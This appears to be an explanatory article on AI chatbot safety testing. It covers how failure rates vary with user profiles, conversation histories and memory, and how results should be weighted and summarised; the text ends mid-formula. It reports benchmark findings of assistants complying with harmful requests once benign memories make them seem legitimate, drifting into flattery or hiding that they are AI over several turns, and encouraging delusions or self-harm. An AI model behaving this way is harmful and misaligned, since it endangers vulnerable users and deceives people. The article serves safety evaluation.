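# Covering the combinatorial space of user profiles and histories in safety testing

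## Why safety test results depend on the user and the history

Testers usually measure a chatbot's safety by sending it hundreds or thousands of messages, each in a fresh conversation, and calculating the percentage of answers that could do harm. But whether an answer does harm depends on who reads it, and the answer itself depends on what the chatbot has already seen from that person. The percentage therefore describes results for an anonymous user at the start of a first conversation, though people tend to quote it as a property of the chatbot.

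*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user asking "How long can a person go without eating?" Most people who ask this are curious, and the usual answer (a healthy person with water may last one to two months) does them no harm. For someone with anorexia, the same answer can make the illness worse. The assistant's response may also depend on earlier conversations. If the user has mentioned skipping meals several times over some weeks, the assistant might have saved a note that they enjoy fasting. That note might alert the assistant to an eating disorder, or it might lead the assistant to treat the question as part of a hobby. A tester who sends only the question can't find out whether either happens.

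### Terms and notation

Let u stand for the *user profile*, the traits of a user that may change what is safe, such as age, health, mood, knowledge and aims. Let h stand for the *history*, which is everything from earlier turns and sessions that can affect the assistant's present answer, including the notes, called memory, that many products now keep between sessions. A *failure* is an answer or conversation that breaks a stated safety criterion for that user. Testers can hardly ask people in a crisis to hold thousands of trial conversations, so they mostly use a *simulated user*, a language model told to play a user with a given profile. A *judge*, either a person or another model, decides whether a conversation contains a failure.

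The quantity of interest is p(u,h), the probability of failure given profile u and history h. It helps to take it apart. For a fixed request, the assistant produces answer y with some probability P(y | h). Let F(y; u,h) equal 1 if that answer is a failure for this user in this situation, and 0 otherwise. Then

p(u,h) = Σ P(y | h) · F(y; u,h), summed over all possible answers y.

If the request is not fixed, one also averages over what such a user would ask. The profile u appears only in F. The assistant doesn't see the user's traits directly, only what the history reveals about them, correctly or not. A test can therefore go wrong by judging the answer for the wrong person or by eliciting it under the wrong history. *PSG-Agent* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same notation for assistants that act on a user's behalf, with a risk score for each action that depends on a user profile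 and an interaction history.

### The same request from a different user

Yeonjun In and colleagues gave an early definition of user-specific safety in February 2025. They count an answer as unsafe if it is safe for the general population but puts a particular group of users at risk, and a model passes if it recognises the risk and refuses. Their test, U-SafeBench, has 157 profiles, all of them medical conditions or criminal records, and 1,936 pairs of a profile and an instruction. In 1,507 pairs, the instruction is harmful given the profile. The other 429 reuse such instructions with a harmless profile, such as a healthy adult with no criminal record, to catch models that refuse everything.

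The harmful instructions came from three sources. Human annotators reviewed an older collection of attack prompts from the AI company Anthropic and matched each prompt with a profile that would make it dangerous, such as a convicted arsonist for a question about starting a fire quickly. GPT-4o generated more questions for each profile. Templates were used to create shopping requests, such as an order for alcohol from a pregnant user. The tested model receives the profile in its prompt, and a small language model classifies its response as refusal or compliance. These classifications matched those of human annotators in 92 of 100 sampled cases.

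The 18 models refused 18.6% of the harmful instructions on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most, at 63.8%, and GPT-4o refused 31.9%. For comparison, In and colleagues cite a score of over 99% for GPT-4 on a benchmark of generally harmful prompts.

The 18.6% is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because it depends on the mix of requests, a problem that matters well beyond this benchmark. The models refused 43.1% of the harmful questions but only 9.9% of the harmful shopping and similar tasks, so an average of 18.6% implies that about three quarters of the harmful pairs are tasks. With an even split, the same answers would have scored 26.5%. The scoring also counts only refusal as safe, so an assistant that answered the fasting question carefully and pointed to help for eating disorders would probably fail. In addition, the models date from 2024 or earlier. Even so, the gap between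 the two kinds of score is far too large for any reweighting to close. Some of the gap came from models failing to apply relevant information they had. When In and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet first list what it should not tell such a user and only then answer, its score rose to 83.5% with no loss of helpfulness.

A more basic limitation is that U-SafeBench gives the model the user's profile, whereas few people start a conversation by stating their diagnosis. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,181 scenarios, each combining an image, a question and a profile of twelve attributes, and its main test hides the profile from the model. Eight models answered directly 86–99% of the time when they could have asked for more information, and without the profile none scored above 2.6 out of 5 in any of twelve subject areas. All eight did substantially better when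 given the profile, so they could handle the risk but rarely noticed that they lacked the facts to assess it.

Other tests have varied the cases or the judging. Wu and colleagues built about 2,900 cases in which a small change of profile is meant to flip the right decision between allowing and refusing, and had GPT-4o write a chat history for each. Kempermann and colleagues, in *Safe for Whom?* (2025), compared judges who knew the user's circumstances with judges who did not. Profiles also matter among high-risk users. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), general-purpose chatbots averaged 6.8 warning signs per trial when talking to a simulated elderly widow and 2.5 when talking to a simulated young man, though both were at the same stage of a crisis.

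### The same request after a different history

Some histories ought to change the answer. Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *DailySafe*, isolated this effect in 60 everyday conversations by editing a single earlier message and keeping the final request, the images and the assistant's earlier replies fixed. In one of them a user wants to park in a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance, having said earlier that the vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres high. Four recent models went along with the plan in 3–17% of trials when the earlier message left the danger in place, and in 71–85% when it removed it. So good models do follow a conversation, at least over three or four turns. Many others do not: on the full set of 195 conversations, the share that 16 models handled safely ran from 2.9% to 92.7%. (The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, was also the model with the highest score.)

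Histories that ought to make no difference are more troubling. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether ordinary personal memories make an assistant accept requests that are harmful from anyone. Its benchmark, PS-Bench, gives the assistant the past conversations of ten fictional users, which cover hobbies, work and plans and contain nothing malicious. The harmful requests come from five existing safety benchmarks and fall into eight categories, including self-harm, abuse and financial crime. Guo and colleagues ran five models, each with five memory systems (LDAgent, A-Mem, Mem0, MemOS and MemU), which save material from past chats and retrieve what seems relevant to a new message. Each request came with three retrieved memories, except in the comparison runs, which used the same instructions and no memories.

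| Model | Harmful answers without memory | With memory, lowest to highest of five systems | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% | 69–102% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% | 16–28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% | 69–112% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% | 62–158% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% | 138–244% |

The average rate rose in all 25 combinations, with increases ranging from under 4 to about 22 percentage points. The relative increases are a little misleading because a low starting rate inflates them. Guo and colleagues call the mechanism *intent legitimation*, in which the model treats a request as innocent because the memories suggest an innocent reason for it. In their example, memories of a user's hiking trips lead the assistant to interpret a dangerous request about fire as a question about campfires.

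In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues added harmless conversations on a single theme, such as money worries or loneliness, to the prompt. Harmful answers increased mainly in the categories that matched the theme, which is evidence against the idea that any extra text weakens a model's refusals. The effect also differed between users. In a harder version, where the requests fit the user's own life, it was largest for a bereaved user who relied on the assistant for emotional support and smallest for one whose chats were mostly routine. Ten fictional users are too few to show which traits cause these differences. Each harmful request was also a single message with no follow-up, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if the user kept asking.

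The risk also seems to grow as memory accumulates. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, froze an office assistant's memory at successive points in a stream of about 4,000 harmless interactions and gave it the same 40 requests each time. They counted a violation only if the assistant without memory had answered the same request safely. The violation rate climbed to between 30% and 50% with memory systems that search widely through past interactions, but stayed mostly between 10% and 20% with one that keeps only recent material. These rates don't reflect ordinary office use because the requests had already caused problems in a pilot run, though randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at a lower level. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, tested 18 models for two failures that memory makes possible. The median failure rate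 was 53% for bringing personal facts into conversations where they don't belong and 97% for flattering the user's stored opinions.

A history need not be weeks long to matter. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, wrote a set of rules on social behaviour, under which an assistant should not, for example, flatter the user, claim human feelings or hide that it is an AI from someone who treats it as a person. They had three models answer 90 opening messages, and a simulated user then carried each of the 270 conversations on for three more exchanges. A case is one conversation together with one rule that its opening message tempts models to break, and there were 1,125 cases. Where the first answer had kept the rule, the model broke it within the next three exchanges in 45.9% of cases. (Where the first answer had already broken it, the figure was 82.4%.)

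The same data give a lower failure rate when counted per message. Among the cases with a clean start, 25.6% of the answers broke the rule at the second turn, rising to 31.5% at the fourth. If the turns were independent, over 60% of these cases would have included a violation, so the violations must cluster in certain conversations. A failure rate therefore means little unless it is specified as per message, per conversation or per user over some period.

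The 45.9% figure needs careful interpretation because Huang and colleagues chose opening messages that tend to make models break rules, the three models date from 2024 and 2025, and breaking one of these rules does not necessarily harm a user. They also ran newer models on 229 real conversations in which problems began after the first turn. Claude Opus 5.5 broke at least one rule in 69% of these conversations, compared with 53% of the single opening messages. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 47% and 41%. Some of the increase occurs because longer conversations give models more chances to fail. But the models' ranking also changed, so someone who chose a model by its first answers could choose badly. The older Claude Opus 4.6, for example, ranked sixth on opening messages and 14th of 16 on conversations.

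### Counting the profiles and histories

If twelve traits matter, the number that Sun and colleagues used, and each has only four values, there are 4^12 = 16,777,216 possible profiles. A year of roughly weekly use gives a history of 50 sessions. If each session is one of ten broad kinds, such as homework help, small talk or a quarrel at home, there are 10^50 possible histories, since order may matter, and about 1.7 × 10^57 pairs of profile and history. A machine that had run a billion conversations every second since the Big Bang would have finished about 4 × 10^26. Even with no history, testing every profile once on 400 prompts takes 6.7 billion conversations. At one cent each, that costs 67 million dollars, which the developer would have to pay again for the next version of the model.

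This count somewhat overstates the difficulty, because many of the combinations describe nobody and most traits make no difference to most requests. A small sample can also represent a very large population if it is drawn from the whole of it, which is how a pollster can estimate the views of a hundred million voters from a thousand of them. A plain list of prompts samples only one combination, an unknown user with an empty history. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the sizes of some well-known lists: 400 items in HarmBench, 5,694 in AIR-Bench 2024 and 11,435 in SafetyBench. SafetyBench has almost thirty times as many items as HarmBench, but if each item starts a new conversation with an unknown user, it adds no profiles or histories. U-SafeBench varies the profile but leaves out earlier conversations, while PS-Bench varies the history for only ten people.

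Anyone testing an assistant has to decide which users and uses the result should describe, and whether it should cover the average user, the worst-off few per cent or the single worst case. The tester then has to choose which users to test first, write their profiles, and check that a language model plays them believably. There are millions of combinations of traits, so the tester picks a few hundred or a few thousand, and replaces a year of sessions with a history short enough to run. The right method depends on whether failures occur in one conversation in ten or one in a hundred thousand, and on whether the goal is to find the worst histories or to measure how common bad ones are. The budget can't cover everything, so the tester has to divide it among groups of users. After the tests, the tester still has to work out what can be concluded about the combinations that nobody tried.

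## Which users and how much use the results should describe

A failure rate is an average over some group of users and conversations, and the tester has to choose the group. That group is the *reference population*. Let w(u,h) be the share of all use that comes from people with profile u and history h. Then

failure rate = Σ w(u,h) · p(u,h), summed over all profiles and histories.

The failure rate depends on both the assistant's behaviour, p, and the mix of its users, w. Two testers who agree on every p(u,h) will still report different failure rates if they assume different mixes of users.

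To define w, the tester has to name the product, countries, ages, languages, period and model version. A usable definition might be "adults in Britain who use the free app in English with memory switched on, from January to March 2027, with one named version of the model". These details can matter a lot, since the results of Guo and colleagues depended on whether memory was switched on, and people presumably ask about different things in exam season and in the school holidays. Developers of self-driving cars write a similar statement, called an operational design domain, about the roads and weather their cars may drive in. The tester still has to choose whether to report the average over these users or the rate among the worst-off few per cent.

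### Operational profiles in software testing

John Musa, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, developed the idea for ordinary software in the 1980s under the name *operational profile*. In course slides, Musa (1999) defined it as the complete set of a system's functions and their probabilities. In his example of a call-forwarding service, the probability is 0.18 that a call is a voice call answered by a subscriber without a pager. Testers draw test cases in the same proportions as the profile, so the share of test cases that fail estimates the share of uses that will fail for customers. If the proportions are wrong, the estimate will be wrong too. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990), also from Bell Laboratories, describes a large industrial system whose reliability in trials with outside users differed from the prediction. The engineers attributed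 the gap to a difference between the two operational profiles.

The method only partly applies to chatbots. Williams and Musa (2014), in *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, point out that some faults never surface in normal use and so never affect the reliability customers experience. Testers of a telephone system can reasonably ignore such faults. But an assistant with a billion users will encounter very rare combinations of user and history every day, and some of them could lead to a death. A tester who sampled purely by frequency would spend most of the budget on common requests, such as those for recipes and emails.

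A list of functions describes a chatbot in too little detail, and software engineers have made the same complaint about ordinary programs. A chatbot has more or less one function, answering messages, so its operational profile has to list users and histories instead.

### Messages, conversations and users

Musa defines reliability as the probability that a system runs without failure for a stated time or number of "natural units". The obvious unit for a telephone exchange is a call, but for an assistant it could be a message, a conversation or a user over some period, and the reliability figure depends on which unit is chosen.

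In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 99 hold 10 conversations each in a month and one holds 1,000, just over half of the 1,990 total. The ordinary users' conversations contain 4 answers each and fail 1% of the time, while the heavy user's contain 40 answers each and fail 5% of the time. An average of 59.9 conversations fail in the month, and each failed conversation contains exactly one bad answer.

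| Unit | Calculation | Failure rate | Heavy user's share of the units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 59.9 of 43,960 answers | 0.14% | 91% |
| Conversation | 59.9 of 1,990 conversations | 3.0% | 50% |
| User over one month | 10.5 of 100 users meet a failure | 10.5% | 1% |

All three rates are correct, but anyone who wants to know how many people run into trouble needs the last one. A company that wants to publish a low rate will prefer the first.

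Real data can be just as lopsided. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. One of them contributed 121,415 messages and another 67,759, together 48% of the total, while the smallest log has 125. A percentage of all messages therefore largely describes two people. Moore and colleagues avoided this in their chart of the main patterns by calculating a rate for each participant and then averaging those rates.

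These logs cannot give a failure rate for chatbot users in general, however they are averaged. The participants volunteered, many of them through a support group, and Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so all 19 logs show delusional thinking. The chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10% of the 69 messages that expressed suicidal thoughts, but that rate doesn't generalize either, because the conversations came from people who already knew that things had gone badly. The logs are still very good material for writing test histories.

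OpenAI has published estimates for all ChatGPT users, counted in two units. They come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

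(The message figure in the suicide row uses a broader definition that includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.) These figures show how often people in certain kinds of trouble appear, which helps set the weights w. They aren't failure rates, so p remains unknown. A random sample of 10,000 weekly users would include about seven who show signs of psychosis or mania, while the same number of random messages would include about one with such signs. A tester looking for these people should therefore sample users.

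The length of the period matters as well, because the weekly figure of 0.07% is consistent with very different yearly figures. In a fixed set of users who are all active every week, the share over a year is still 0.07% if the same people show signs of psychosis or mania each week. If different people show them each week, the share over a year is 52 times as large, or 3.6%.

Rare signs are also hard to count. OpenAI compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 0.07% of users show such signs, and a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It will flag 0.16% of users, more than twice the true share, and about six in ten of those flagged will be false alarms. OpenAI calls its figures initial estimates that may change materially, so a tester who uses them as weights should try values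 several times higher and lower.

The choice of population also affects how much better a new model seems to be. OpenAI tested an update of GPT-5 on difficult conversations, chosen because they were likely to go wrong. In those about mental health, the share with a substandard answer fell from 73% to 8%, a relative drop of 89%, while OpenAI estimated a drop of 65% in real traffic. The drop was also larger on the test set for emotional reliance (94% compared with 80%), but slightly smaller for suicide and self-harm (about 61% compared with 65%). A hard test set can therefore overstate or understate progress, and OpenAI warns that its error rates do not represent average traffic.

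### How exposure adds up

A failure rate per user depends on how much each person uses the assistant. If every conversation fails with probability p, independently of the others, then someone who holds n conversations meets at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the chance of a failure in each conversation, p, is 1 in 10,000, a user with 20 conversations has a 0.2% chance of encountering a failure and a user with 2,000 has an 18% chance. A user who has five or six conversations a day reaches about 2,000 in a year.

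Failures are probably not independent, though. One person's conversations share a profile and often a set of stored memories, so if one conversation goes wrong, the next is more likely to go wrong too. Suppose the average failure rate is still 1 in 10,000, but 1% of users have a rate of 1 in 100 and everyone else has none. After 20 conversations each, 0.18% of users have met a failure, almost the same share as if everyone had the same rate. After 2,000 conversations each, the share is 1% instead of 18%, and each of those affected has met about 20 failures. The total number of failures is the same in both cases. A tester who ran 20 conversations per simulated user could hardly tell whether the risk was spread over everyone or concentrated on a few people who would meet failures repeatedly.

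Dependence can also raise the figure. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found more violations as an assistant accumulated harmless memories. If p climbs steadily from 1 to 5 in 10,000 over the 2,000 conversations, the chance of at least one failure is 45%. A tester who measured p only for new users and put it into the formula would get 18%. It seems safer to test simulated users with different amounts of past use and report the results for each amount separately.

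### How unevenly the risk is spread

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used language models to look for emotional cues in over 3 million ChatGPT conversations. The cues included users seeking support or expressing affection, and the assistant using pet names. The study compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day. Every kind of cue appeared more often in the power users' conversations, in some cases more than twice as often.

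Phang and colleagues then examined about 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English. Most of these users rarely or never showed most of the cues. The cues were concentrated in the top tenth of users, and a small number of people showed them in over half of their conversations. Heavy use alone is therefore a poor way to find emotionally involved users.

The study doesn't show how concentrated the cues are among all users, because it measured concentration only within an extreme group and only in voice conversations, which set off most of the classifiers 3 to 10 times as often as text did. It also ranked users separately for each cue, so the top tenth for loneliness may be different people from the top tenth for pet names. A cue is also not in itself a failure, since someone can tell a chatbot about a bad day without being harmed.

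Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, came closer to measuring harm. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people held with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. The most common severe form, found in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), was potential distortion of beliefs, for example when the assistant confirms a delusion. About 1 in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user.

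The rates depended heavily on the subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. The overall average would therefore be far too low an estimate for a company that built a dating coach on the same model.

Sharma and colleagues judged each conversation in isolation, so their results give no rate per user. The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, which could have come from 1,140 people or from a few dozen. The sample also covers a single week before Christmas and a mixture of models, and the first filter removed conversations with malicious users. These choices are sensible for a study of disempowerment, but they may not suit other uses of the figures.

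### Public logs, missing people and a changing public

Most outside testers have no access to company data and rely on public logs. One of the best known is WildChat, whose makers offered free access to GPT models to people who agreed to share their conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared it with 812,650 conversations from 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. They sampled about 250 Copilot users for each number of active days, so that the sample would include enough of the rare heavy users to study.

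WildChat users most resembled the heaviest Copilot users. Hicke and Tomlinson compared the mix of topics using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence from WildChat was 0.28 for the least active Copilot users and 0.19 for the most active. Even among people who were active on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat conversations and 5.1% of Copilot conversations, while creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%. WildChat also contains large batches of near-identical prompts that look automated.

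WildChat has a worse problem for testing histories, because it identifies users only by a hashed IP address, which changes when they switch networks and which several people may share. After removing suspicious addresses, Hicke and Tomlinson had 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, an average of fewer than 1.4 each. A sample from WildChat will therefore include very few realistic histories, even though it has plenty of realistic messages.

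Testers who know how their sample differs from the reference population can correct for it by *reweighting*. They work out the failure rate r_g in each group g, and then combine these rates using each group's true share W_g of the population:

failure rate = Σ W_g · r_g, summed over all groups.

Suppose a tester runs 900 conversations in English and 100 in other languages, and finds failure rates of 1% and 3%. The raw average is 1.2%. But people who mainly use languages other than English now make up over half of ChatGPT's active users, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Weighting the two groups equally gives a rate of 2.0%. This estimate is less precise, because three quarters of it comes from three failures in 100 conversations. The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, rises from about 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points.

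The shares have to be in the right unit, because a group's share of messages can differ from its share of users. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a regularly updated page of usage statistics, gives the share of messages that each age group sends. If people over 35 sent 30% of the messages but half as many per person as younger people, they would make up 46% of the users.

Reweighting also assumes that the people sampled resemble the rest of their group, which may not be true. Sharma and colleagues analysed over 500,000 older conversations that users had rated and found that disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Risky subjects had become more popular, but the rates also rose within those subjects. A tester who measured each subject's rate in 2024 and later updated only the mix of subjects would have missed part of the increase.

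Reweighting can't correct for a group that is missing from the sample. OpenAI's adoption figures leave out everyone under 18, a group many safety testers would prioritize. The Signals page excludes business accounts, and its age groups cover only people who stated their age. Other people are missing because they don't use assistants yet. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts use at over 50% of the population in some countries but probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. For all these missing groups, testers have to write profiles from other sources, such as health surveys or interviews, and guess the weights.

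ChatGPT's users are also changing quickly. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) lists Haiti and the Dominican Republic among the countries that rose fastest in messages per person in the first quarter of 2026. By August, more than a billion people were using ChatGPT. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) shows that in France and Czechia, the share of messages sent by people over 35 had grown by more than 10 percentage points in a year.

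If such a shift moves a share ΔW of the population from a group with failure rate r₁ to one with failure rate r₂, the overall failure rate changes by ΔW · (r₂ − r₁). For example, moving 10% of the population from a group with a 1% failure rate to one with a 3% rate adds 0.2 percentage points. That change is small, but it could hide a real improvement from one model version to the next. Testers who compare versions should therefore use the same weights for both and report the effect of the new weights separately.

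Hicke and Tomlinson found that one such shift, among Copilot's users, was mostly due to newcomers with different habits. The users as a group came to write more complex messages and attempt more demanding tasks, but individual users changed much less. So testers probably can't keep a set of simulated users up to date just by giving the old ones longer histories, and should add new profiles as new kinds of people arrive. But OpenAI found that people sent 50% more messages per day six months after signing up than at the start, so their exposure grows even if their habits stay the same.

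### Heavy use as a cause or a sign of trouble

If heavy users' conversations do fail more often, long use may be the cause, because it changes the history h: memories accumulate, the assistant picks up the user's opinions, and the user may see less of other people. Alternatively, these users may have already been lonely or unwell, which is a difference in the profile u, and turned to the assistant more as a result. If long use is the cause, testers need long histories, and limits on daily use might prevent harm. If the trouble came first, testers need profiles of people in trouble, who may be at risk from the first conversation, and limits would prevent much less harm.

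In the best experiment so far, Phang and colleagues recruited 2,539 people for a four-week trial of ChatGPT, and 981 completed it. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Participants who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end and socialised less, and the heaviest users became more emotionally dependent on it. The trial can't show that use caused these changes, because participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the required five minutes a day. Their loneliness and dependence at the start also predicted how they felt at the end, and those who started out lonelier showed more emotional cues in their conversations.

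However, the most common combination among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with a free choice of topic, which suggests that the product's design affects how much people use it. This complicates one of the trial's better-known results, that voice users did better than text users after adjustment for time spent. If the type of voice affects time spent, adjusting for time can remove part of the effect the trial was meant to measure.

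Observations over time are no clearer. Among the ChatGPT power users, emotional cues mostly stayed level or declined, though they increased in a small group. That looks more like a stable trait than gradually growing dependence, but people entered the power-user group on an unusually busy day, so some decline afterward is to be expected. Moore and colleagues found that conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to bring it up.

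Testers can answer part of the question with simulated users, because they can give each one any amount of past use. If the same profile gets histories of 20, 200 and 2,000 conversations, any rise in p(u,h) must come from the history. Testers can measure the effect of the profile by giving different profiles the same history. This separates the effects of profile and history on the assistant's behaviour, but not on the user's state of mind, because a simulated user doesn't become lonelier after a year of talking to a chatbot unless the tester writes that into the profile.

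## Average, quantile and worst-case safety claims

Even a tester who knew every user's failure rate would have to summarize those rates before publishing them. Let r(u) be the probability that user u meets at least one failure in a month of normal use. The *mean* is the average of r(u) over all users. A *quantile* is the lowest rate x for which at least a stated share of users have r(u) ≤ x. For the 99th percentile, that share is 99%. The *tail mean* is the average of r(u) among a stated worst-off share of users, such as the worst 1%. The *maximum* is the highest r(u). People in finance call the quantile "value at risk" and the tail mean "conditional value at risk".

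Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, write the first three as one formula. If Q(β) is the quantile at level β, then

summary = ∫ Ψ(β) · Q(β) dβ, from β = 0 to β = 1,

where the weights Ψ(β) add up to 1. Equal weights everywhere give the mean, all the weight at one level gives a quantile, and equal weights on the top 1% with none elsewhere give the tail mean. Choosing a summary therefore means deciding whose failures count.

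Suppose a product has 1,000 users. For 990 of them the rate is 0.1%, for nine it is 5%, and for one it is 60%.

| Summary | Value | Sentence a developer might publish |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.204% | In an average month, about 2 in 1,000 users meet a failure. |
| 99th percentile | 0.1% | For 99% of users, the chance of meeting a failure in a month is at most 0.1%. |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 10.5% | Among the 1% of users at highest risk, about one in ten meets a failure each month. |
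| Maximum | 60% | No user has more than a 60% chance of meeting a failure in a month. |

All four sentences are true of the same product, although the highest figure is 600 times the lowest.

### What the average leaves out

The mean is the only one of the four that gives the total number of people affected. In a population of a million with the same proportions, a mean of 0.204% corresponds to 2,040 people meeting a failure each month. A developer who wants to minimize that number should pick the model version with the lowest mean. The mean is also the easiest to estimate, because every tested user contributes equally. Most of the benchmarks described so far report averages, and Musa's reliability figures are averages too.

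But a small group has little effect on the mean. Suppose a new version cuts the rate for the 990 ordinary users from 0.1% to 0.02% and raises the worst user's rate from 60% to 100%. The mean falls from 0.204% to 0.165%, so the new version looks safer, even though the worst user is now certain to experience a failure.

Real failures cluster like this. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports a test of 34 models on medical questions. On the average question, 12.0% of the models made a high-risk error, but on each of the 15 worst questions, 52.9% to 97.1% did. U-SafeBench provides some evidence that failures also cluster by user. When In and colleagues calculated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score separately for each profile, they found little or no risk for some profiles and much more for others. The model tended to do better with well-known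 crimes and illnesses, and its failures included overlooking gout, heart attacks and stomach cancer. Each profile had only about ten harmful instructions, so some of the difference between profiles must be chance.

### Quantiles and tail means

A quantile claim is a guarantee for a stated share of users. It requires no assumption about how the rates are distributed, and a single extreme result hardly affects it. Nuclear engineers make similar claims. According to *Non-parametric Order Statistics*, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance treats a 95% probability as enough to show that a reactor core would stay coolable after losing its coolant. In a chatbot example from Zollo and colleagues, a company wants 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of answers have a toxicity score below 0.05.

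A quantile does not reflect how high failure rates are beyond the cutoff. In the example, the 99th percentile would still be 0.1% if all ten of the worst-off users were certain to experience a failure. It can also jump, since one more user with a rate of 5% would raise the 99th percentile from 0.1% to 5%. A promise to 99% of a billion users leaves out ten million people. The reactor engineers accept a 5% chance of a bad outcome in an accident that is itself very unlikely, which is different from accepting a bad outcome for 5% of the public.

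The tail mean counts every rate beyond the cut. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) use it as their main measure of social harm. They gave 901 prompts on sensitive subjects to 11 models, and three judge models scored the answers for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. They combined these scores into one risk number per prompt and averaged it over the worst 5% of prompts for each model. They propose that a developer set a limit on this tail mean and rule out any model that exceeds it, however low its average risk.

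Their best example is a pair of models with nearly equal averages, 0.46 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.45 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini has the slightly worse average but the better tail mean, 3.50 against 3.78. However, the two measures otherwise rank all 11 models in the same order. The worst 5% is only about 45 prompts, so the gap between these two models could be due to chance. The case for the tail mean is therefore stronger in principle than in these results. But the results concern prompts, and rankings could change more when the worst-off group consists of users.

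Tail means are often unstable because they rest on only a few users. In the example, the user with the 60% rate accounts for more than half of the 10.5% tail mean. A random sample of 1,000 people from a large population with the same proportions has a 37% chance of including nobody like that, and the tail mean would then be about 4.5%. The tail mean also depends on the share of users it covers, and for the worst 5% it is only 2.2%. Developers should fix the share in advance, because they may be tempted to choose it after seeing the results. With that precaution, the tail mean seems the best figure to publish alongside the average.

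### Claims about the worst case

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) argues that for high-stakes risks, "even a single failure can be catastrophic". A developer worried about such harms would like to publish a worst-case figure.

Sampling cannot establish a worst-case safety claim, because the next user might be worse than all those tested, and nobody can list all the histories that open-ended conversation might produce. A single bad conversation can disprove the claim. A developer can make such a claim only about something that doesn't depend on the conversation. For example, an assistant with no access to a bank account can't make a payment from it, whatever the user says.

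### Sample sizes for quantile claims

Testers can calculate how many users a quantile claim needs. If they draw users at random, each has a probability of 1 − s of falling outside the worst share s. The probability that all N users fall outside it is (1 − s)^N. To have a 95% chance of including at least one user from the worst share, the tester needs

(1 − s)^N ≤ 0.05, which gives N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − s).

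For the worst 1%, N is 299. For the worst 0.1% it is 2,995, and for the worst one in a million it is about 3 million. A handy approximation is 3/s. (The same arithmetic limits a single failure rate when a test finds no failures.)

Nuclear engineers call this *Wilks' formula*. *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools* attributes its popularity with them to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation. The formula lets a tester say, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of users have a higher rate than the worst of the 299. This limit is usually too cautious. In *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, Hallee and Metzroth (2017) checked it on a bell-shaped distribution and found that the highest of 299 values was on average 24% above the true 99th percentile. A tester with a larger budget can draw 473 users and use the second-highest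 rate as the limit, which reduced the average overshoot to 17% in the same test.

A tail mean is much harder to pin down. Suppose a tester has tried 2,995 random users and the highest rate among them is m. With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of all users have a rate above m. But these users could make up a tenth of the worst 1%, and their rates could be as high as 100%. The limit on the tail mean is therefore

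0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × m.

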